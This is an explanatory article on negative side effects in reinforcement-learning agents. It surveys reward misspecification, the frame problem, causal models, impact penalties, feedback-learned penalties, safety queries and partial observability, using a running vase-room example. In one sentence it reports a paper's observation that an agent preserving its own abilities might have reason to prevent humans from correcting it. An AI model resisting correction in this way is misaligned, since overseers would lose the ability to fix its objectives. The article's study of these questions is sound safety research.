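# Side effects in reinforcement learning and the agent's causal model of its environment

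## What a side effect is and how one can arise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. That behaviour can have side effects, which are changes to the environment that are neither part of the agent's task nor needed to complete it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a self-driving car that its makers tested carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but that drives through puddles without slowing down and soaks people on the pavement. If the reward depends only on travel time, the car earns more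 by not slowing down.

Side effects became a distinct research topic largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which lists five open problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to a general feature of objective functions. A function that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the agent will accept a major disruption in return for a tiny gain on the task. The designer wanted something closer to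 "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Amodei and colleagues sought a general remedy, such as an impact measure (a penalty on change itself), rather than separate fixes to each reward, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job and a remedy that works for one task might carry over to the next.

### The problem an agent solves

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every time step the agent receives the current state and picks an action. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability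 of picking each action in each state. The agent then receives the reward, and the environment moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

In a numerical version of the vase example, made up for this text, a robot has to reach the far side of a room. It receives a reward of 10 for getting there and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting. The direct path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 6 steps and leaves it whole. The people who live there value the vase at 5.

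| | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 6 |
| Vase | breaks | stays whole |
| Reward without the vase | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Reward with the vase | 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

An agent that maximises the reward without the vase takes the direct path, which earns 6, while the detour earns 4. When the reward includes the vase, the agent takes the detour, because the direct path earns only 1 and the detour still earns 4. In both cases, the MDP's state, which the agent observes, can include whether the vase is whole, and the transition function can give the exact consequences of walking into it. Only the reward function differs between the two rows of payoffs.

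An MDP assumes that the agent receives the full state, but robots rarely do. Under partial observability, an agent's observations do not reveal the full state of the environment. For example, a camera mounted too high will not show a vase on the floor. The agent then has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. In principle, one can solve the problem as a new MDP whose states are these beliefs, but the new MDP is usually far larger.

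A world model is whatever an agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict what its actions will lead to. Some agents have an explicit model and use it to test possible plans before they act. Others only learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. Krakovna and colleagues experiment with an agent of this second kind, which uses tabular Q-learning and so stores its estimates in a table. The table contains predictions about the world only to the extent that reward depends on it. If the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the agent estimates the same reward for two futures that differ only in what happens to the vase.

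### Negative and unnecessary side effects

The most exact definitions come from classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Classical planners describe a state by which statements, called fluents, are true in it. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defines a fluent side effect as a fluent whose truth value the plan changed although the goal did not specify that change. In the vase room, the goal is "the robot is at the far side". Taking the direct path makes "the vase is broken" true. This fluent was false at the start and the goal does not mention it, so it is a side effect.

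Applying this definition requires a single plan, its starting state and its final state. The definition works because classical planning assumes that nobody else acts and nothing happens by itself. In a room with people in it, a before-and-after comparison would also attribute their changes to the robot, even though "a change the agent makes" means a change the agent causes.

A definition that counts every change the goal doesn't mention as a side effect is also too broad. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, yet if its goal mentions only the omelette, the broken eggs would count as a side effect. This is why the definition at the start includes the words "nor required". A task requires a change if every policy that completes the task causes that change.

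An unnecessary side effect is one that another available policy would have avoided while doing the task about as well. Identifying one therefore requires comparing the agent's policy with policies it did not follow. Inspecting the broken vase, or even watching a recording of the robot breaking it, is not enough, because the same collision would have been necessary if the detour had been bricked up. Definitions in planning also depend on such comparisons. Klassen and colleagues call a plan fluent-preserving if no other plan that reaches the goal has fewer fluent side effects, so checking whether a plan qualifies requires considering all the alternatives.

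"About as well" conceals a number. Write J(π) for the expected task reward of policy π, leaving out anything for the vase. A side effect of π is then unnecessary if some available policy π′ avoids it and

J(π′) ≥ J(π) − ε,

where ε is the loss on the task that one is willing to accept. In the vase room the detour costs 2 units of task reward. With ε = 2 the broken vase was unnecessary, and with ε = 1 it was not, although the room, the robot and the vase are the same. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method with just such a parameter, which they call slack: it caps how far the agent may fall below the best possible task reward in order to reduce side effects. The right value depends on how much people will put up with, so someone has to ask them.

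Some changes fall between required and unnecessary because the agent could avoid them only by doing the task much worse. Researchers differ on whether to call these side effects. If every road to the destination has puddles, Saisubramanian and colleagues call the splash an unavoidable side effect. Under the definition above, it is not a side effect because the trip required it, and the question is whether the trip was worth making.

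A side effect is negative if people mind it, which depends on who is affected. Klassen and colleagues imagine a household of several robots and people in which one robot finishes its job still holding the screwdriver. This suits the robot but hinders everyone else who needs the screwdriver. They also built a small test world in which a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. If the truck drives straight there, it blocks three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. If it cleans up some of the oil on the way, it still reaches the factory and blocks only one. Two of the three losses were therefore unnecessary, provided the cleaning takes little effort.

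Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2022), in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, extend the idea of side effects to include unintended changes in what other agents know or believe. For example, if an agent moves someone's keys while tidying, the keys are undamaged but their owner is now wrong about where they are.

Amodei and colleagues see no reason to prevent side effects that everybody likes. But they expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves and a disturbance tends to undo that arrangement. This argument is plausible for a furnished office, but weaker for surroundings that nobody arranged or that many people would like to see changed.

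### The frame problem

Amodei and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues both connect side effects with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes first posed in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). It concerns programs that reason about actions in formal logic. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. From the two rules one can prove that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because nothing rules out that moving it changed its colour.

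The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action does not change, for example that moving an object does not affect its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N axioms. Logicians wanted to replace these axioms with a default, the common sense law of inertia, by which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Formalising that default took decades, because ordinary logic does not allow rules with an open-ended list of exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

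Side effects resemble the frame problem in that both would require someone to write an endless list, yet people manage without one. A person who asks for the box to be moved across the room also implicitly asks for everything else to stay as it is. The lists differ because frame axioms record what actions do, whereas a reward designer would have to record what people want preserved. A solution to the frame problem lets an agent predict compactly that the direct path breaks the vase and leaves the wallpaper alone, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the vase intact.

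Assuming inertia by default can even hide a side effect. In STRIPS, a standard planning language that Klassen and colleagues use, each action has lists of the statements it makes true and the statements it makes false, and every other statement keeps its truth value. If the lists for "move forward" omit what happens to vases, the planner will predict that an intact vase stays intact, even when the move would break it.

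Philosophers have turned the technical puzzle into a wider one about relevance, which remains in dispute. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it must update its beliefs. The cup has moved, the teapot has not, and a spoon that was resting in the cup has moved with it. To save computation, many programs revise only the beliefs that the action obviously affects. Such a program misses the spoon's movement because its goal had nothing to do with spoons, and side effects are often changes of this kind.

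The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Under this definition, switching the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The claim that most actions leave most things unchanged is therefore true only under a sensible choice of properties, and a count of altered fluents depends on the same choice.

### Causes, interventions and confounders

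So far "breaks" and "leads to" have had their everyday meaning. The standard way to make them precise is the structural causal model, a set of variables with equations saying how each is produced by its causes. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four ingredients: variables inside the model, background variables that the model leaves unexplained, one equation for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background ones. Each equation has the form

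vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variables that directly cause Vᵢ (its "parents") and uᵢ for the background factors that affect it. The arrow is there because the equation works in one direction only: the path determines the number of steps, and altering the step counter does not move the robot.

A causal graph shows only which variables directly affect which others, with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. Suppose a human operator steers the robot across the vase room for some weeks while the robot records everything. The operator takes the detour when people are around. People also sometimes knock the vase over. The reward is the one that omits the vase.

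```
        People in the room
          |            |
          v            v
        Path -------> Vase
          |
          v
        Steps ------> Reward
```

The equations set Steps to 4 if the path is direct and 6 if it is the detour, and Reward to 10 − Steps. Vase is "broken" if the path is direct or somebody bumps into the vase. During these weeks, Path depends on who is in the room. There is no arrow from Vase to Reward.

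An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside. In the model, do(Path = direct) replaces the equation for Path with the constant "direct" and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrow from People to Path. Observing that the path was direct, by contrast, leaves the model intact and selects the recorded days on which the operator went straight, which were also the days when the room was empty.

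People in the room are a confounder, a common cause of two variables that can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. In the graph above, the path does affect the vase, so the records mix that effect with the influence of the people. If we deleted the arrow from Path to Vase, so that the robot passed without touching anything, the records would still show more breakages on detour days, even though the detour caused none of them. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which a patient's age affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the chance of recovery, and the worse treatment looks better in the records.

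In an MDP, p(s′ | s, a) can mean how often s′ followed a when someone else was choosing the actions (an observational probability), or how often it will follow when the agent sets a (an interventional one). Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the textbook MDP represents only one of these, and they give a stock-keeping problem in which the two differ. An agent that has tried every action itself, at random, has interventional data, but one that learned from recordings of other people's behaviour may not.

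### Three candidate causes

Return to the vase room, and let the reward include the vase. The agent does not know for certain what will happen on the direct path. It believes that the vase will break with probability p. The direct path is then worth 6 − 5p in expectation and the detour is worth 4, so the agent takes the detour only when

6 − 5p < 4, that is, when p > 0.4.

An agent that puts the probability of breaking the vase at p = 0.3 walks straight through it, even though its reward function values the vase exactly as its owners do. The low p may come from a camera that does not show the vase or from a false belief about what a collision does to porcelain, and the expected-reward calculation is the same in both cases.

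That leaves three possible causes of a side effect. The reward may be underspecified, so that the agent correctly predicts that it will break the vase but loses no reward for doing so. The environment may be only partly observable, so that the agent would lose reward for breaking the vase but cannot see it. Or the agent's world model may be wrong about cause and effect, so that the agent sees the vase and would lose reward for breaking it, but predicts that the vase will survive.

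Researchers classify side effects differently. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the process went wrong, and they attribute side effects to a wrong objective function, which does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They put agents with the right objective but imperfect beliefs in a separate class. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute side effects to incomplete knowledge and hold that they occur even when the objective matches what the user wants. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise treat side effects as something that happens in the real world, not in the planner's model of it. Their list of ways people come to write incomplete goals can cover both kinds of failure. A designer may never have thought of the vase, or may have seen no need to forbid breaking it because breakage was impossible in the model.

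The causes can also act together. Suppose the reward omits the vase and the agent wrongly puts p at 0.1. If we correct only the reward, the agent still values the direct path at 5.5 and the detour at 4. The direct path also wins, by 6 to 4, if we correct only the belief, because the reward still does not depend on the vase. The agent takes the detour only if we correct both.

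## Rewards that leave things out

Suppose the robot in the vase room sees everything and predicts every consequence correctly, so that only its reward is at fault. It predicts what each available policy would lead to, including what would happen to the vase, then picks the policy whose predicted outcome scores highest under its reward function. That function has no term for the vase, so the robot rejects the detour because it is two steps longer.

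Even a much smaller advantage would have led the robot to take the direct path. If the reward subtracted w for a broken vase, the robot would take that path whenever the detour reduced its reward by more than w. Leaving the vase out amounts to setting w to zero, so a reduction of 0.001 is enough. If the two paths earned exactly the same reward, the choice would depend on how the algorithm breaks ties, for example by the order in which a programmer listed the actions. If the path around the vase were the shorter one, the vase would stay intact by luck.

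Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, describe reinforcement-learning agents as indifferent to anything the designer inadvertently left out of the reward. They explain that designers leave so much out because it is easy to forget a preference that one's surroundings already satisfy. For example, someone giving directions through a tidy room has no reason to think about broken vases.

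Better knowledge does not help such an agent. The reward has no term for the vase, so the direct path is worth 6 however likely the robot thinks a breakage is. Better knowledge can even cause harm, because a robot that mistakes the vase for a fixed pillar will walk around it but will walk through it after learning that it gives way. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use this independence from the agent's knowledge to define side effects tied to the reward function as those that would still occur if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for that function.

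Some rewards favour damage rather than just ignoring it. Suppose the designer wants a clean floor and adds a reward of 3 for sweeping up shards. The direct path now earns 9 (ignoring the time that sweeping takes). The owners value the vase at 5, but subtracting that amount for breaking it only lowers the direct path to 4, the same as the detour. Under the original reward, any penalty above 2 would have made the detour better. The intervention do(Vase = whole), which protects the vase while holding the path fixed, distinguishes the two rewards. On the direct path, the robot still earns 6 under the original reward, but its earnings under the sweeping reward fall from 9 to 6.

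A reward can also favour an action that happens to do damage. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, simulate a robot that loses up to 1 unit of reward for each bare cell it crosses and nothing for each carpeted one. The robot therefore goes out of its way to walk on carpets, and dirties them. Its reward has no term for dirt, and it would earn just as much if somebody had covered the carpets in plastic. Even so, a penalty for dirtying the carpets would keep the robot off them only if it outweighed what the robot gains by walking there.

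Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should treat its surroundings regardless of the task. Designers usually get the task part roughly right because they are thinking about the task. The remedies below are attempts to supply the environment part or to do without it.

### Acting before the true reward is known

A designer who has left something out may notice later and correct the reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, make this correction part of the agent's problem. They start from an assistance game, in which a human knows the true reward function and an assistant has to maximise it without knowing it. In their "delayed specification" version, the assistant begins with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and learns nothing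 more about the true one until the human reveals it in full at a random time t. Both players see the full state of the environment, and the human only communicates.

Once the assistant knows the true reward, it simply follows the best policy for it. Before that, as Turner and colleagues prove, it should maximise the expected value of

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ).

Here R̄ is the average of the candidate reward functions. V̄(s) is the average, over the same candidates, of the most reward the assistant could earn from state s if it knew which candidate was true. The assistant therefore balances its average reward now against how much it could earn, on average, after the correction.

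The vase room shows why this protects things. Suppose the robot will learn the true reward once it has crossed the room. It thinks the owners are equally likely to give 6 for an intact vase or 6 for a broken one, which they might want for a mosaic. R̄ is therefore the same whether or not the vase is broken, as the original reward was. But the robot can break an intact vase later and cannot mend a broken one. If it takes the detour, it earns 4 and then 6 whichever the owners want, for a total of 10. If it takes the direct path, it breaks the vase and earns 6, then has a half chance of earning another 6, for an expected total of 9. A robot that expected no correction would compare only 6 with 4 and take the direct path.

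If the correction has the same probability p of arriving at every step, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP, which is far easier to solve than a general problem with hidden information. In one form of this result, the agent maximises R̄ minus a penalty for the future value it has lost compared with some default policy. The weight on the penalty is p/(1 − p), the odds of a correction at any given step. This weight approaches zero as p does, falling from 1 when p = 0.5 to about 0.01 when p = 0.01. Turner and colleagues comment that it goes to infinity instead, but a limit of zero fits better with their other remark that an agent whose correction never comes can do no better than maximise R̄.

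In their experiments, Turner and colleagues used the game to evaluate agents and did not solve it. They compared two agents in two small grid worlds. One maximised only the given reward, and the other used attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other rewards. In the first world the agent can irreversibly shove a crate into a corner, and in the second it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. The experimenters "corrected" each agent after 10 of 20 steps and scored it on reward functions it had never seen.

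With 1,000 random reward functions, the penalised agent scored higher on 78% in the crate world but on only 49% in the other, and Turner and colleagues do not know why the two differ. It led by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds when the reward function punished the side effect, and trailed by only 2 and 20 when the exact opposite function rewarded it. An agent that scores well under one reward and nearly as well as its rival under the opposite reward can still pursue either goal. The results from random functions are weaker evidence because few people have random preferences.

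The human in this game states their whole reward function at once, which real people seldom do. The agent also cannot delay the correction, because its actions don't affect when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues point out that outside the model, an agent that protects its own ability to achieve things may have a reason to prevent people from correcting it. The distribution over reward functions is also hard to specify.

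Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, object to methods that reward an agent for preserving its own abilities, and argue that effects on others need explicit consideration. A robot that finishes its job still holding the screwdriver has kept all its own options but removed some of everybody else's. In principle the game can account for this, because the candidate rewards can include what other people are able to do, but somebody has to include it.

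### Learning a penalty from feedback

An agent with an incomplete reward function can learn about side effects from people's complaints. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) keep the task reward unchanged and have the deployed agent learn a second function that penalizes side effects. The same three researchers give a fuller account in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

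The agent starts with a model that is good enough for its task, but with no knowledge of its side effects. It gathers feedback on particular actions in particular states, then uses a random forest, a standard regression method, to predict the penalty for every other action and state. The agent then plans again, keeping the task reward and the penalty separate instead of adding them together. It discards actions that would lose too much task reward and minimises the penalty among the rest. To stay within its total slack, δ, the agent may at each step choose only actions whose expected task reward is within (1 − γ)δ of the best.

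Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. Their method solves the task twice, first with no restrictions and then with every harmful action forbidden, and subtracts the first result from the second. In the vase room this gives 6 − 4 = 2. If the task has no solution without the harmful actions, the method returns infinity and a person has to choose the slack.

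The experiments compared several kinds of feedback in simulation. In one domain, an agent pushed a box across a 15 × 15 grid with some areas of delicate floor, and in the other, a car drove past puddles, some with pedestrians beside them. The penalty was 10 for each severe side effect and 5 for each mild one.

- Corrections, where a person watches the agent, stops it at a bad action and shows it a better one, needed the fewest samples. They also require constant supervision.
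- Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions, and strict approval or disapproval of such actions, reduced the damage considerably after 500 samples. People can seldom state exact penalties, however, and may struggle to judge an action out of context.
- Lenient approval, which objects only to severe effects, left the agent ignorant of mild ones.
- Demonstrations of the whole task did not always minimise the damage, however many the agent received, because they contain no information about states that the demonstrator never visited. They were still better than no feedback.

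Strict approval worked less well when every route caused some damage, because the agent could not distinguish a mild side effect from a severe one.

All this feedback came from a program that knew the right answers. Human feedback is harder to interpret. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as choices that carry information about a reward. According to the paper, empirical studies show that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations. If they expect a robot to break several vases, they might praise it for breaking only one.

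The method fails if the agent's description of the world lacks the feature that matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the floor surface from the box-pushing agent's state, so the state included only whether the agent was pushing the box. The agent then received a penalty for pushing in some places but not others. It could not tell these places apart, and it avoided the damage less well. For such cases they propose that a person rearrange the room instead, for example by rolling up the rug.

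The penalty must also apply to single actions, so it can miss harm that results only from a sequence of actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical, because the agent often learns about damage by causing it and gives its task priority. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends learned penalties with slack to groups of cooperating agents. In two test domains, the agents did better when they coordinated than when each dealt with side effects alone.

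### Asking which features may change

An agent can avoid breaking even the first vase if it asks beforehand what it may change. Zhang and colleagues describe each state by a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and sort the features into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It does not know whether it may change the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until somebody says otherwise. It then computes the best policy that always keeps the locked and unknown features at their initial values.

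Such a lock also works on the robot that seeks out carpets. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, but a locked carpet stays off limits regardless of the reward. However, the agent may take absurdly long routes around things that nobody cares about, so it needs to ask questions, but not too many.

The algorithm first finds out which questions could matter. In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a room with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The algorithm finds the best policy with nothing locked, which crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet, so that no policy may change it, and solves again. The new policy moves a box and opens a door. The algorithm continues to lock what each new policy would change until no new features turn up. Only the carpet, two boxes and one door matter. The robot need not ask about the third box, because no answer would lead it to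 move that box.

If the robot may ask about only k features, it chooses them by minimax regret. For each possible question, it works out the most reward it could lose by not asking a different one, then picks the question with the smallest such loss. Suppose the vase room also has a rug. The route through the vase earns 6, the route over the rug earns 5 and the long way round earns 4, and the robot may ask about one item. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the vase is off limits and the rug is fine. The robot then takes the long way and earns 4, when asking about the rug would have earned it 5, so its regret is 1. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is off limits and the vase is fine. It then takes the long way and earns 4 instead of 6, a regret of 2, so it should ask about the vase.

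Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets placed at random. They kept one row and one column clear so that a safe route always existed. Their algorithm always found a query as good as the one exhaustive search found, and found it faster. Its advantage over a greedy shortcut was largest when the robot could ask about four features and ten were relevant. The trials measured the quality of the queries and the time needed to compute them, but did not involve human users.

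If no safe route exists, the agent has to keep asking questions. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, aims to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that the agent stops work if there is no safe policy. This is little help to a user who would have accepted a slightly dirty carpet. The method also protects only the features on the list. If the agent's states do not record where the cat is, the agent cannot lock the cat's position or ask about it.

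### Reading preferences from the state of the world

The state of the room is evidence of what its owners want. If people have walked through the room for months and the vase is still whole, they have probably been avoiding the vase. Shah and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It takes the state s₀ in which the robot finds the world, a model of how the world works, a list of features, and an assumption about how long a person, Alice, has been acting there. It returns a weight for each feature, which estimates how much Alice likes or dislikes that feature.

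The algorithm looks for the weights θ that make the observed state most probable:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every past that ends in s₀, of the probability of that past if Alice's reward has weights θ.

The method assumes that Alice usually picks the better action, and that her choice is more reliable when more is at stake. Suppose she has crossed the vase room ten times. If she chose between the two paths by coin toss each time, the vase would survive with probability 1/1,024, whereas it would nearly always survive if she cared about it. Seeing the vase intact just once is therefore strong evidence that she cares. The robot adds the inferred reward to the reward it was given and maximises the sum.

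Shah and colleagues compared this with alternatives including using the given reward alone and subtracting a penalty for losing access to states (the relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues).

| Test world | Given reward alone | Penalty for lost states | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's usual route | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
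| Apples to gather, with no reward given for it | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits the train | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | fails |

The battery worlds show how an inferred preference differs from a blanket penalty. Putting a battery into the train uses the battery up for good, so the penalty discourages it. An agent that infers preferences sees that one battery is already gone and the train is running, and concludes that Alice wants the train to run. It can therefore make an irreversible change that she would welcome.

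In the last world, Alice's route never took her near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could not infer her preference from its survival and broke the vase. But when the robot did not know where Alice had started, it also considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase, and it then left the vase intact. The robot also learns little about Alice if it assumes she was there for too short a time. If it assumes too long a stay, it still learns what to leave alone but underestimates how much she values her tasks, because it infers that someone who gathered only two apples in a hundred steps did not want apples much.

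Some preferences leave no such trace. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they value it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots and a potentially important one for more capable systems. They acknowledge that their robot needs hand-coded features and a correct model of the world. Without a model, it could not tell which aspects of the room Alice caused, and it could not learn a model from a single snapshot.

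### Whether anything can replace a complete list

All these remedies face the objection that nobody can list every possible harm in advance. Lindner and colleagues describe the environment part of the reward as having to cover everything that could happen beyond the task. A designer who can forget the vase when writing the reward can presumably also forget it when writing the correction.

The usual reply is that a default can replace the list. Zhang and colleagues' agent leaves a feature unchanged unless someone has said it may change, so the vase is protected even if the designer forgets to mention it. An impact penalty applies a softer default to everything at once, and Lindner and colleagues describe it as a coarse approximation to the missing part of the reward. Uncertainty can have a similar effect. The assistant in the delayed-specification game protects the vase because it does not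 yet know what people want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method, which automatically generates an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks.

A default spares the designer from judging each effect separately, but it treats harmful and harmless effects alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller earns reward for output and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty does not fix this, since a high enough penalty just makes the controller shut the plant down. Someone has to specify that toxins are worse than oxygen, which is the kind of judgment the default was meant to avoid. Someone must also choose which features the default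 protects, or which reward functions the agent considers possible. This is less work than assigning a value to every outcome, but an omission here does the same damage as one in the reward.

Three of the four remedies also assume that the agent already predicts its effects correctly. Turner and colleagues' assistant has to work out what it could still achieve from each state, Zhang and colleagues give their agent the complete MDP, and Shah and colleagues' robot simulates the past with a model it assumes is correct. Suppose the model used by the robot in the vase room wrongly predicts that porcelain survives a collision. The robot can treat the vase as locked and still take the direct path, because its model predicts that the vase will stay whole. A learned penalty avoids this problem. A person who sees the vase break can attach the penalty to the step that broke it, and the robot can then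 avoid that step without knowing anything about porcelain. But the robot must still recognise when it is about to take such a step again, which requires being able to see the vase.

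## When the agent cannot see what it changes

Suppose the reward in the vase room now subtracts 5 for a broken vase, as the owners would want, and the robot's causal model predicts that porcelain breaks when something walks into it. The owners sometimes keep the vase on the direct path and sometimes on a shelf, but the robot's camera is too high to show the floor. Although its reward and causal model are both correct, the robot can still break the vase because it cannot see whether the vase is in its way.

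### Acting on a belief

Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the MDP with a set of observations and a function p(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer receives the state, so it keeps a belief state, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define as a probability distribution over the possible states. After each action and observation, it computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

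b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying it by the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A belief lets an agent remember what it can no longer observe. Suppose the robot sees the vase from the doorway, then picks up a box that blocks its camera. Its belief still includes the vase, because vases do not move by themselves. Many reinforcement-learning agents have no such memory and choose each action from the current observation alone, partly because planning with beliefs takes so much computation. *PriPG-RL* (2026) shows that such an agent in effect solves a different MDP, whose transition probabilities average over all the hidden states that fit the current observation. With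 the box in front of its camera, a memoryless robot acts on an average of all the rooms in which it has carried a box, so it may walk into a vase that it saw five seconds earlier.

### What a look is worth

If the camera doesn't capture the floor at all and the vase stands on the direct path with probability 0.2, the direct path is worth 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 5 and the detour is worth 4. A robot that reasons correctly therefore takes the direct path and breaks the vase on one trip in five.

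It might do better by looking first. Suppose it can tilt its camera down at a cost of c. If it sees the vase it takes the detour and earns 4, and if the path is clear it earns 6, so looking is worth

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 − c = 5.6 − c.

This beats 5 only when c is below 0.6. At a higher price the robot should walk on without looking.

The same calculation works for any probability q that the vase is on the path. If q is below 0.4, the robot would take the direct path without looking, and a look is worth 3q. If q is above 0.4, it would take the detour without looking, and a look is worth 2(1 − q). A look is worth the most, 1.2, at q = 0.4, where the two paths are equally good. At q = 0.01, it is worth only 0.03.

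A poor camera lowers these figures. With q back at 0.2, suppose the camera reports a vase 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. After a report, the robot's belief that there is a vase rises to 0.69 and it takes the detour. Without a report, its belief falls to 0.03 and it goes direct. The look is now worth 0.38, and the robot still breaks the vase on 2% of its trips. If the camera is right only 60% of the time, whether or not there is a vase, a report raises the belief to 0.27. That is still below 0.4, so the robot goes direct whatever the camera shows, and the look is worth nothing. An observation has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) is part of the research on active measuring, which studies agents that have to decide when to observe, given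 that observing reduces their reward.

Suppose looking reduces the reward by 0.7, and the robot takes the direct path and breaks the vase. The breakage is a side effect, but the risk was reasonable given what the robot knew. Leaving the vase out of the reward, the direct path earns 6 and looking first earns 4.9, so looking would have given up 1.1 units of task reward to prevent 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected damage. Correcting the reward would not have prevented the breakage, because the reward was already correct. The damage may still count as unnecessary under the earlier definition, which depends on how much task reward the robot must give up to avoid the damage but not on how likely the damage was. Anyone willing to give up 1.1 units on the task would say that the robot could have avoided it.

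This defence of the robot depends on the 0.2 being right. If the vase stands on the path half the time, the direct path is worth only 3.5, and the robot should have taken the detour. The manufacturer also partly determines how much the robot loses by looking. With a lower camera, it would have lost almost nothing, so a risk that was reasonable for the robot to take may still result from the manufacturer's bad decision.

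### The object, the effect and the missing variable

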